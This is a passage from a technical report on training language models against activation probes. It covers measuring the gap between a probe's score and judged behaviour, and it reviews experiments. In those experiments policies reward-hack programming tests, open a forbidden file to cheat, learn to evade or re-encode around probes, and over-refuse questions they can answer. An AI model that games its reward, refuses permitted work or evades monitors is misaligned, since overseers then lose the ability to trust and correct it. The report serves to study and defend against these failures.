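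The researchers found some signs that policies had learned to escape their monitors, but they had too few failed runs to be sure. In runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, while in the other runs it stayed about the same or improved. In the failed probe-screening run, screening eventually removed more than half of the answers. Hacks that the probe missed then made up most of the remaining answers used for training, which made the problem worse.

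False alarms also reduced the number of problems the models solved. Across the runs, models trained with more accurate monitors solved more problems, with a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. When a penalty applies to a whole answer, training also discourages the harmless parts of it. A developer who measured only the hack rate would miss this loss.

The benchmark needs a different baseline from the gap formula's. The starting model almost never hacked, so comparing the model before and after a successful run shows no improvement in behaviour. The penalty's benefit appears only in comparison with the unprotected runs, where hacking reached 79%. The full tests are a strong check on hacking because a successful hack earned its reward without passing them. However, they were not held out of training, since they were also the intended reward.

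Related work extends these tests to other behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds medical conversations in which part of the reward favours sycophancy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also includes false claims in biographies, and reports that models can learn to evade even highly accurate probes. In its programming experiments, monitors that gave the policy more information during training suppressed hacking better but were evaded more often. The benchmark's first result is therefore better evidence that a probe penalty can work than that it will keep working.

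### A correctness probe as the only reward

The clearest failure comes from Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a student report for a reinforcement-learning course at Stanford. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A simple program can check any answer exactly. The model was a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already fine-tuned on the puzzle.

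The students first trained the model with the exact checker as the reward. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to its activations at the end of its reasoning, to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct. The probe's AUROC on new problems was 0.98. Picking the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. On the half of problems where the probe was most confident, the model was right 98% of the time.

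The students then replaced the checker with the probe's score. In one run, which started from the model they had already trained with the checker, the probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps and accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from the model before that training, the probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1 and concern the same event, a correct answer, so the gap formula applies more directly here than in most of the earlier studies. The match isn't perfect, because the students fitted the probe to equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which can distort its probabilities. The figures below are for the first run, in percentage points.

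| Step | Probe score | Accuracy | Probe score minus accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 57 | −12 | 0 |
| 20 | 56 | 58 | −2 | 10 |
| 30 | 55 | 53 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 69 | 53 | 16 | 28 |
| 60 | 95 | 39 | 56 | 68 |
| 99 | 99 | 32 | 67 | 79 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy tracked the difference between probe score and accuracy, and concluded that the two moved together for about 30 steps before separating. But their gains already differed by step 20, when the probe score had risen 11 points and accuracy had risen 1. The difference between them had shrunk only because the probe score started below accuracy, so its faster rise brought the two closer at first.

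The choice of measure also changes which run looks worse. At the end of training, the probe score exceeded accuracy by 67 points in the first run and 82 in the second. But in the second run, it was already 17 points above accuracy before training began. After subtracting the starting differences, the gaps are 79 and 65 points, so optimisation raised the probe score relative to accuracy more in the first run.

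A separate test after training graded only the first answer in each response. Accuracy was even lower on this test, at 24% for the first run (down from 55%) and 7% for the second (down from 29%).

The students traced the failure to features of the text that had often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Before the model was trained on the probe, a count of these features correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the second run's final model, the features appeared throughout and the correlation was about 0.03. This combines two variants of Goodhart's law. The features had never made an answer correct (the causal variant), and training moved the model's answers into a range where the features no longer indicated correctness (the extremal variant).

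The same probe had improved accuracy when it chose among 16 answers. Those answers all came from the existing model, and the features were still informative for the texts that model wrote. Reinforcement learning kept changing the mix of texts until the features were no longer informative.

Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe. But in this report's terms, the score was detached and training followed only the first gradient term. The probe read a copy of the model that the students reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, rather than a frozen base model, so the activations for a given text could drift. The changes in the text seem sufficient to explain most of the collapse, but measuring how much drift contributed would require a rerun with a frozen copy.

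The students also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. They added the direction to the activations and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random direction instead. Before training on the probe, the difference ranged from −7 to +2 points, depending on the strength of the addition. After training, it reached +8 points at one strength, and they interpret this as the direction having begun to influence answers. The evidence is weak, because with about 100 test cases per condition, the standard error of the difference is around 6 points if the samples are independent.

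Two gentler uses of the probe did not cause a collapse. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the checker's. The checker gave a wrong answer at most 0.1, so a high probe score could not raise its reward above 0.1. Accuracy on first answers was 61%, compared with 58% for training on the checker alone. In the other, the probe selected the four answers it scored highest out of eight for each problem, and the checker supplied the reward. Accuracy was 60%. Neither gain was significant under the students' more cautious test.

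They also proposed using the probe only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make training less noisy. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

average of [b ∇log π_θ(y)] = b ∇ Σ π_θ(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The policy can't gain anything by influencing such a baseline, so training would not teach it to exploit the probe's errors. The students wrote the code for this but had not compared it with ordinary training.

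This was a course project with one run per starting point, and the probe-reward runs used only one small model. Its main finding is still hard to dismiss because an exact checker measured accuracy, so a judge's error could not have made a large rise look like a fall. The project shows that high AUROC doesn't make a probe safe to optimise against, but it doesn't show how often probes will fail in this way.

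### What the small gaps had in common

Unlike the repair and programming experiments, the failed Countdown runs relied on the probe's score alone, apart from a weak KL penalty.

| Study | Use of the probe | Other parts of the reward | Judged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | main reward for a repair | checks that the text was readable and specific | successful repairs rose from 17% to 52% |
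| Wong and colleagues | penalty for suspected hacks | flawed program tests | 0% hacking, compared with 79% without the penalty |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | only reward | none | accuracy fell from 57% to 32% and from 30% to 17% |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | multiplied by the checker's score | exact checker | accuracy of 61%, compared with 58% without the probe |

The last two rows are the best evidence that other parts of the reward matter, because the model, task and number of steps were the same. But they compare a reward that includes the right answer with one that does not, and developers use probes when no exact checker exists. The readability checks used by Prasad and colleagues could not have distinguished true corrections from false ones, so something else must have kept their probes useful.

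Scoring text on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model is one candidate, and the one they emphasise. It can't be enough on its own, because the policy can still find texts that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave also scored text this way, and when their detector was weak, their policies lied in most answers and almost entirely escaped detection. None of the three newer projects ran the same experiment with and without a frozen copy.

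The amount and variety of the probes' training data may matter more. The correction probe learned from about 490,000 graded repairs, many of them failures that resembled successes. The Countdown probe learned from a small model's answers to a few hundred puzzles, in which good style and correct arithmetic tended to occur together. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting a probe to examples that have one without the other, but they did not try it. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether the gap widens when a policy is trained against probes fitted to less data, as it does for reward models.

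The desired behaviour may also have been easier to learn in some tasks. A model can withdraw a doubtful claim without knowing the right answer, and Qwen3-4B could avoid the penalty by writing ordinary programs, as it had before training. In Countdown, by contrast, a very small model had to get better at arithmetic to raise its score honestly. This fits the suggestion by Prasad and colleagues that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe. Testing this explanation would require varying the difficulty of the task while keeping the probe fixed.

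The KL penalty also differed. Its weight was 0.02 in the repair experiment and 0.001 in Countdown, though the training methods are too different to compare these numbers directly. Cundy and Gleave found that a stronger penalty could make a policy much more honest when the detector was mediocre, so the penalty could be part of the explanation. Training length is a less likely explanation, because the Countdown runs failed within 100 steps, whereas the programming runs lasted 200 and the repair runs 360, with far more answers in each step.

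## A procedure for measuring the gap

To find out how much of a probe's apparent improvement is real, a developer needs the probe and an independent judge to rate the same outputs, in the same units, at several points in training. Few of the studies so far did all of this. The plan also has to come before the training run, because a developer who chooses the judge after seeing the results may pick, without meaning to, the one that makes them look best. The procedure has five steps:

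1. Write down the target behaviour, the test prompts and the judge's instructions before training.
2. Choose a judge that shares neither its model nor its labels with the probe.
3. Use the starting model's outputs to convert the probe's score into a predicted rate of bad behaviour.
4. At several checkpoints, score one set of outputs with both the probe and the judge, and record the KL divergence from the starting model.
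5. Have people label a random sample of outputs from the starting model and from the trained one.

### Choosing the target and the judge

A target such as "fewer harmful answers" is too vague to measure. In the harmlessness runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, the best checkpoints trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They more often steered the request towards something harmless, gave an answer with no usable content, or produced broken text. A judge that scored usable harmful content found a large improvement, but one that counted refusals would have found almost none. Both measurements are reasonable, so the developer has to choose one in advance.

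A language model may not judge by the written definition even when its instructions include it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly applied their own standard of safety, even when the instructions gave a different one. A developer can check for this by hand-labelling examples on which the written definition and the usual idea of safety disagree, and seeing which one the judge follows.

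A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also gave conflicting verdicts on the same input. A judge that works well on violent content therefore needs a separate check before it grades financial advice.

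The second step guards against errors that the probe and the judge share, because shared errors hide part of the gap. Taking the probe's training labels and the judge's grades from the same source is a common weakness in published work, because one strong model is often the cheapest source of both.

Using a judge from a different company helps only partly, because it often makes the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared four judges from four developers on short factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Human labels are the only real protection against mistakes that most language models make.

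### Putting both on one scale

Another common mistake is to compare the two scores in their raw units. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, when the probes stayed fixed during training, the probe loss went to zero while StrongREJECT, a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, stayed above 0.40. This is clear evidence of a gap, but subtracting one number from the other doesn't give its size because they are in different units.

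Calibration solves this by turning the probe's raw score s into a probability that the judge will call the output bad:

p(s) = σ(as + b)

where σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The developer collects outputs from the starting model, has the judge label them, and finds a and b by logistic regression. The average of p(s) over a set of outputs is then the probe-implied rate of bad behaviour. Logistic regression makes this average equal to the judged rate on the data used for fitting, so on new prompts of the same kind the two rates should start out nearly equal.

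The average can be right even if the individual probabilities are wrong. To check them, the developer can group new outputs by predicted probability and compare each group's average probability with its judged rate. Prasad and colleagues checked calibration and also read the probes' predictions on sample texts to look for inconsistencies.

After calibration, the probe-implied rate is a forecast of the rate the judge would report if probe scores had the same relation to its verdicts as before training. The gap is the error in that forecast. If the relation is the same within a prompt as across prompts, calibration already makes the same allowance for noise as the regression formula, so any remaining gap needs another explanation.

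The developer must keep a and b fixed for the whole run, because refitting them on a later checkpoint would pull the probe-implied rate back to the judged rate and hide the gap. The probe must also read activations from the same model as it did during optimisation. This is the frozen base model if that model supplied the reward, or the trained model if gradients passed through the probe.

### A worked measurement

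Let P₀ and P₁ be the probe-implied rates of bad behaviour before and after training, and J₀ and J₁ the judged rates. An improvement is now a fall, so

gap = (P₀ − P₁) − (J₀ − J₁)

realised share = (J₀ − J₁) / (P₀ − P₁)

The realised share is the fraction of the probe's apparent gain that the judge confirms. It is negative if the behaviour got worse while the probe's score improved, and above 1 if the behaviour improved more than the probe's score indicated. It means little when the probe's score has hardly moved, because that change is the denominator and is then close to zero.

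In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts not used in training or calibration, with one output per prompt. During training, the probe-implied rate falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the judged rate falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The probe's gain is 0.30 and the judged gain is 0.12, so the gap is 0.18 and the realised share is 40%.

The final judged rate has a standard error of

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

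and the starting rate has one of about 0.015. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the judged gain of 0.12 would have a standard error of 0.021, which is about 7 percentage points on the realised share. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the true figure smaller. To get a standard error for the gap itself, the developer can calculate the probe's improvement minus the judge's for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of these 1,000 differences by √1,000. This leaves out any uncertainty in a and b.

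The final checkpoint doesn't show how the model got there. Suppose the developer had also measured three earlier ones:

| KL (nats) | Probe-implied rate | Judged rate | Gap | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 40% |

The judged rate is the same at 5 nats as at 20, so the last three quarters of the optimisation produced no net improvement in it. A developer who measured only the final model would know that 60% of the apparent gain was illusory, but not that an earlier checkpoint was just as good and much closer to the starting model. The checkpoint at 10 nats is not clearly better than either, because the difference between 0.26 and 0.28 is about one standard error.

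Choosing a checkpoint by its judged rate is a mild form of optimisation against the judge, so the final figure should come from fresh prompts. Fel and colleagues, for example, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to be less harmful and considered only checkpoints that still answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions. The checkpoint they selected for their frozen-base reward answered exactly 80% of that set, down from 98% before training. On safe questions they had not used for selection, it answered 67%, down from 91%. The model answered fewer of these questions even before training, but the drop was also larger, at 24 points compared with 18.

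### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge in the example also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true rate of bad behaviour is θ, the judge flags

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

of all outputs. The first term is the bad outputs it catches and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

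θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with q₀ and q₁ estimated from human-labelled outputs. Without a correction, a judge's errors make low rates look higher and high rates look lower than they are.

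If the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.85 and the corrected rates are as follows.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, probe and judge | 0.40 | 0.412 |
| Trained model, judge | 0.28 | 0.271 |
| Trained model, probe | 0.10 | 0.059 |

The judged gain becomes 0.141 and the probe's gain becomes 0.353, so the gap rises from 0.18 to 0.21. Subtracting one corrected rate from another cancels the false-alarm term and leaves the raw difference divided by 0.85. Both gains increase by the same factor, so the realised share is still 40%. The realised share needs no correction if the judge's error rates stay constant.

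The probe's rates need correcting because the developer calibrated the probe to the judge's verdicts, including its errors. Correcting only the judge's rates would leave the probe's gain at 0.30, giving the wrong gap (0.16) and the wrong realised share (47%). A probe calibrated to human labels would not need the correction.

The formula can also give impossible values. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags about 5% of outputs even if none of them is bad, so a probe-implied rate below 0.05 gives a negative corrected rate. A negative rate is a sign that training has pushed the probe's scores outside the range in which they predicted the judge's verdicts.

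Correction makes the estimate less precise, because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs that the judge graded, m₀ the number that people labelled acceptable and m₁ the number that people labelled bad. If people label 200 random outputs from the trained model, about 54 of them will be bad. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 0.026, compared with 0.014 for the uncorrected one, and a 95% confidence interval is about 0.10 wide. The same 200 human labels would give a standard error of 0.031 without any judge, so 1,000 machine verdicts add only modestly to the precision. (Lee and colleagues mention 200 labels as enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, but in their example the corrected rate is zero, so the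 interval can extend in only one direction.)

### When training changes the judge's errors

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad outputs changes, as it should during successful training. But the correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and training could change them if the bad outputs that remain are harder to recognise.

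Suppose the judge in the example flags 90% of the starting model's bad outputs but only 70% of the trained model's, with its specificity unchanged. The trained model's true rate is then

(0.28 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.354

The true improvement is 0.058, the gap is 0.30 and the realised share is 16%. At a sensitivity of about 0.61, there would be no improvement. The judge would report a rate of 0.28 in each of these cases, so the developer can't determine which is true from its verdicts alone.

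Changes of this size do occur. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models write answers to school maths problems and judge them without seeing the correct answers, then trained the models to prefer the answers that passed. The independent judgement was a hidden comparison with the correct answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

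Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the final pass rate with the judge's original error rates would give an estimated accuracy of about 92%, so the correction would do almost nothing. The judge's error rates should change less in a probe experiment, because the model isn't trained on the judge's verdicts. But Zhou also had two judges from other model families grade the same answers, and they too accepted more of the wrong ones after training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. With these judges' original error rates, the formula would estimate the trained model's accuracy at about 39% using the Llama judge and 79% using the Gemma judge.

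These results come from a setting that favours the failure, because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the judge's pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, compared with 72% when it was only told to redo the calculation. A developer whose target has definite right answers should therefore make the judge commit to its own answer first, though it is less clear how to do this for a target such as harmfulness. Requiring three judges from different families to agree helped much less, since together they still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

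Safety judges have a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels in tests with adversarial prompts. It found that judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on another's, and in some cases did little better than chance. A heavily trained model may differ from its starting point as much as two separate models differ from each other.

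The fifth step remedies this by having people label outputs from the start and end of training. The labellers should not know which model wrote an output or what the judge decided. They should label a random sample, because labelling only the outputs that the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the bad outputs it missed.

In the example, suppose people label 200 outputs from each model. They find 82 bad outputs from the starting model, 74 of which the judge flagged, and 71 from the trained model, 50 of which it flagged. The judge's sensitivity has dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, a difference of about three standard errors. A drop to 0.80 would be less than two standard errors and could easily go unnoticed, though it would still reduce the realised share from 40% to about 30%.

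Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes measuring the difference in the judge's Youden's J between the two models and reporting it with a confidence interval. J is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In the example, J falls from 0.85 to 0.65. If the interval excludes zero, the two models should not share one set of error rates. They may still need separate rates if it includes zero.

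A real comparison in the same paper shows that correcting with shared error rates can make a judge's estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

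When the judge's error rates differ, Fiedler found that an estimator called PPI++ usually behaved better. It starts from the human labels on the model being measured:

estimated rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The second term corrects for an unrepresentative sample. In the example, people called 71 of 200 outputs from the trained model bad, a rate of 0.355. If the judge had flagged 27% of those 200 but 28% of all 1,000, the sample would contain slightly too few bad outputs. The best λ is about 0.74 here, so the estimate would rise by 0.007 to 0.362. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels alone. This is safer than the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it can still give a wrong answer. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead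 of 4.8, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

### Controls

The probe may not have caused all of the change between the model before training and the model after it, so the most important control is a run with the same data and number of steps but no probe. Suppose this run lowers the judged rate in the example from 0.40 to 0.35 and the probe-implied rate from 0.40 to 0.36. Adding the probe then lowered the judged rate by a further 0.07 and the probe-implied rate by a further 0.26, so about 27% of the further fall in the probe-implied rate was real, compared with 40% in the simple before-and-after calculation.

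The control can also show a benefit that the before-and-after comparison misses, as with the programming penalty that Wong and colleagues tested. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles. The prompt gave only a range for the target number and told the model not to open a file that contained the exact number. With no probe, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. In the runs that penalised a probe's score, it almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

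A second control replaces the probe with a random direction in the activations. Any penalty adds noise to the reward, which could slow training or keep the model near its starting point even if the penalty measures nothing meaningful. Fel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each group of attempts so that the random direction had as much weight as the probe. With the random direction, the model learned to open the file just as it had without a penalty. This is good evidence that the information in the probe, not the mere presence of a penalty, prevented the cheating.

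Training the model with the judge's score as the reward shows what the same method could achieve with a better signal. In the worked example, if this run reached a rate of 0.15, the model was capable of a larger improvement than training against the probe produced. If it also stopped near 0.28, the limit is probably the model or the training method. A judge used as a reward is no longer independent, so people or a second judge have to measure the result.

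This control doesn't set an upper limit on performance. In their harmlessness experiments, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral on a judge's scores in two ways, which lowered its harmfulness score on that same measure from 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.27. A reward based on a direction in the frozen base model's activations lowered it to 0.01. The runs used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal. The judge-trained models also answered more of the safe questions.

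A judge's faults can also carry over to the trained model and be hard to see in the averages. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, a Llama model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states it had known when asked about them in unseen questions, but it still named the capitals of present-day states.

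Yue and Vance compared models trained by judges with models trained on the answer key plus random rejections, matched so that both kinds abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models withheld 25.5 answers they knew, and the others withheld 26.6. Only a breakdown by category showed that the judge-trained models' refusals fell mostly on a few kinds of question. Using a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss. A probe fitted to such a judge's labels might reproduce the same fault, so refusal checks need to cover each category of question separately.

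A model may also refuse questions it can still answer. When Yue and Vance prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. A capability test that counts refusals as errors can't distinguish refusal from lost ability, so a developer should record both the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* required a model to keep at least 95% of its original average score on general benchmarks, as did Fel and colleagues. This is a sensible minimum, but with three benchmarks, a model could meet it while keeping its full score on two and losing 15% on the third. Someone also has to read a sample of the outputs, because benchmarks and a harmfulness score would not necessarily catch a model whose answers had become useless in other ways. When Fel and colleagues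 trained for longer with the frozen-base reward, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless.

Each of these runs should be repeated with several random seeds. The standard error of 0.014 in the worked example reflects variation from the choice of prompts and outputs, but not variation between training runs. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, runs tended to end with either almost no hacking or a great deal. Results also varied between runs when Fel and colleagues simply discarded the attempts that opened the forbidden file, which prevented cheating in only one of three runs. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, four of six runs trained on the answer key ended up saying "I don't know" to every question, and the reported average covers only the other two. Publishing the result of each run avoids this problem.

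### Why the probe's AUROC is not a measure of behaviour

The probe's AUROC on the trained model doesn't measure whether training worked, though some studies report it as if it did. AUROC doesn't depend on how common lies are, so the probe can have the same AUROC on a model that lies in 5% of its answers and one that lies in 50%.

The puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how far a probe's accuracy and a model's behaviour can diverge. They tested the original probe on a fixed set of outputs as each trained model processed them, and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, when gradients had passed through the probe's score during training, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the runs without such gradients. All of these models had almost stopped opening the forbidden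 file, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.57 that training had failed to change behaviour.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a uniform shift in the scores can lower the probe-implied rate while the AUROC stays high and the behaviour stays the same. Of these numbers, only the judged rate measures what the model does. A report on a training run should therefore give the judged rate next to the probe-implied rate, and list the AUROC separately as a property of the detector.

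## What a large gap indicates

A gap shows that the probe's score improved by more than the judged behaviour did, but it doesn't show why. In the worked measurement, the probe-implied rate of bad behaviour fell from 0.40 to 0.10 while the judged rate fell only to 0.28, leaving a gap of 0.18. A noisy probe, a model whose activations have shifted, or a judge that overlooks a real improvement could each produce those figures. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may fix the wrong thing, for example by refitting the probe when the judge was wrong.

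### Five explanations

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | select answers from the starting model until their average score matches the trained model's, then have the judge grade them | these answers show a similar gap |
| A probe that learned a correlate | run the probe on examples that have the concept without the correlate, and the reverse | the score follows the correlate |
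| Text that suits the probe | have the starting model read the trained model's text | the probe still scores the text well, but the judge doesn't |
| Moved representations | have both models read identical text | the two models' activations give different scores |
| Judge error | have people label a random sample without knowing which model wrote it | people find more improvement than the judge did |

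The first test leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if it produces a gap of similar size, selection is enough to explain the gap. Calibration should already have removed most of the regression effect. The test is limited because a heavily trained model's average score may be higher than selection from the starting model can reach.

A developer can run the second test before training starts. Kumar's deception probe would have failed it, because the probe confidently flagged correct answers that the model gave under a deceptive instruction. Often a probe relies on a correlate of the concept and the model also learns to write text that suits the probe. The reliance on a correlate is a fault in the probe, and it produces a gap when training leads the model to write text in which only one of the two, the correlate or the concept, is present.

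Judge error can create a gap even when the probe is right. For example, if the judge in the harmlessness runs with updated probes had counted refusals, almost all of the fall in the probe's score would have looked like a gap.

### Scoring identical text through both models

The most informative of these tests separates a change in what the model writes from a change in how it represents what it reads. Let s₀(y) be the original probe's score for a text y when the starting model reads it, and s₁(y) the score when the trained model reads it. The total change in the average score is the sum of two parts:

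text part = average of s₀ over the trained model's text − average of s₀ over the starting model's text

activation part = average of (s₁ − s₀) over the trained model's text

These correspond to the two terms in the gradient of a probe penalty, but they measure the outcome of a whole training run instead of a single step.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the probe-implied rate is 0.22 when the starting model reads the trained model's text. The text part is then 0.18 (the fall from 0.40 to 0.22), and the activation part is 0.12 (the fall from 0.22 to 0.10). The changed activations account for 0.12 of the gap. Subtracting the judge's confirmed improvement of 0.12 from the text part leaves the other 0.06, which comes from text that the probe rates better than the judge does. If the reward had come from a frozen copy of the starting model, the activation part of that score would be zero by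 construction, and the whole gap would have to come from the text, the probe's noise or the judge.

Fel and colleagues ran a version of this test with text from the starting model. They had each checkpoint read the same held-out examples and applied the original probe to the resulting activations. This keeps the labels fixed and provides plenty of bad examples even after the trained model has stopped producing them. But activations might shift mainly on the kind of text that only the trained model writes, so using text from both models is safer. The developer should compare average scores as well as AUROC.

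A model's activations can change even when no gradients pass through the probe. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) trained models this way, rewarding them for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag. When the starting and trained models were run on identical answers, roughly 30% of the evasion remained, so most of it came from changes in the text.

A shift in activations doesn't prove that training against the probe caused it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues found that the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward. A developer therefore also needs to run the identical-text test on a control model trained for the same length of time without the probe.

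### Five levels of monitoring

Activations that have moved may still contain the concept in a readable form. Fel and colleagues test this with five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original detector to change than the last.

| Level | Detector | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original linear probe | this detector no longer works, though the concept may still be easy to read |
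| 2 | a new linear probe at the same layer | the concept is no longer linearly readable at that layer |
| 3 | a new nonlinear probe at the same layer | the concept may be gone from that layer |
| 4 | a new probe at another layer | the layers tested don't reveal the concept |
| 5 | a different model that reads the input or output | the text doesn't reveal the concept to that model |

Failure at any level may be due to the detector or its data. For example, a small nonlinear probe fitted to few examples may miss a concept that a larger one would find. Success at level 5 does not establish that the trained model represents harmful text as harmful, since a separate model may recognise the text as harmful either way.

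Most failures in language models have been at level 1 only. In a preference-training run with a penalty on sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the cases perfectly. The drop was much larger when Fel and colleagues trained Mistral through a harmfulness probe for 400 updates. That probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it ranked most harmful answers below safe ones, but new linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, so there was little sign that the concept had taken a nonlinear form.

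Recovery at level 2 offers limited reassurance, because fitting a new probe takes fresh labels and a developer who trusts the original probe has no reason to collect them. A backup probe at another layer may not help either. In the Mistral run, the penalty acted at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient had passed back through the earlier layers.

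The original probe can still work after the concept's direction changes. When Mistral was trained on a frozen-base reward, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was 0.84. A probe keeps working as long as the two classes are far enough apart along its direction, relative to the spread within each class.

### Re-encoding, erasure and nonlinear encoding

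Fel and colleagues studied how a concept can become unreadable in an image classifier, where they could control the data closely. They built a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a model could get every training label right using only the background. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds.

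The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training of DINOv2, a vision model, gave 51.6%. They then estimated the direction that represents the background, from pictures of 64 birds on both backgrounds, and penalised the classifier for relying on it. Applying the penalty at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

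This penalty acts on what the classifier uses, not on a probe's score, but it creates a similar conflict. Using the background still helps the classifier predict the training labels, while the penalty covers only one way of representing the background. The experiment produced three kinds of change.

A large gap can indicate re-encoding, in which the model moves information to a direction that the original probe misses but a new linear probe can find. In one experiment, a classifier was penalised for using a direction that represented the background. When the penalty stayed on that direction, the classifier became insensitive to it but represented the background along a new one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. When the direction was re-estimated only every 5,000 steps, the classifier came to rely on the background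 again after each update.

**Erasure.** One of the penalties was the square of a product:

(⟨∇s, v⟩ × ⟨z, v⟩)²

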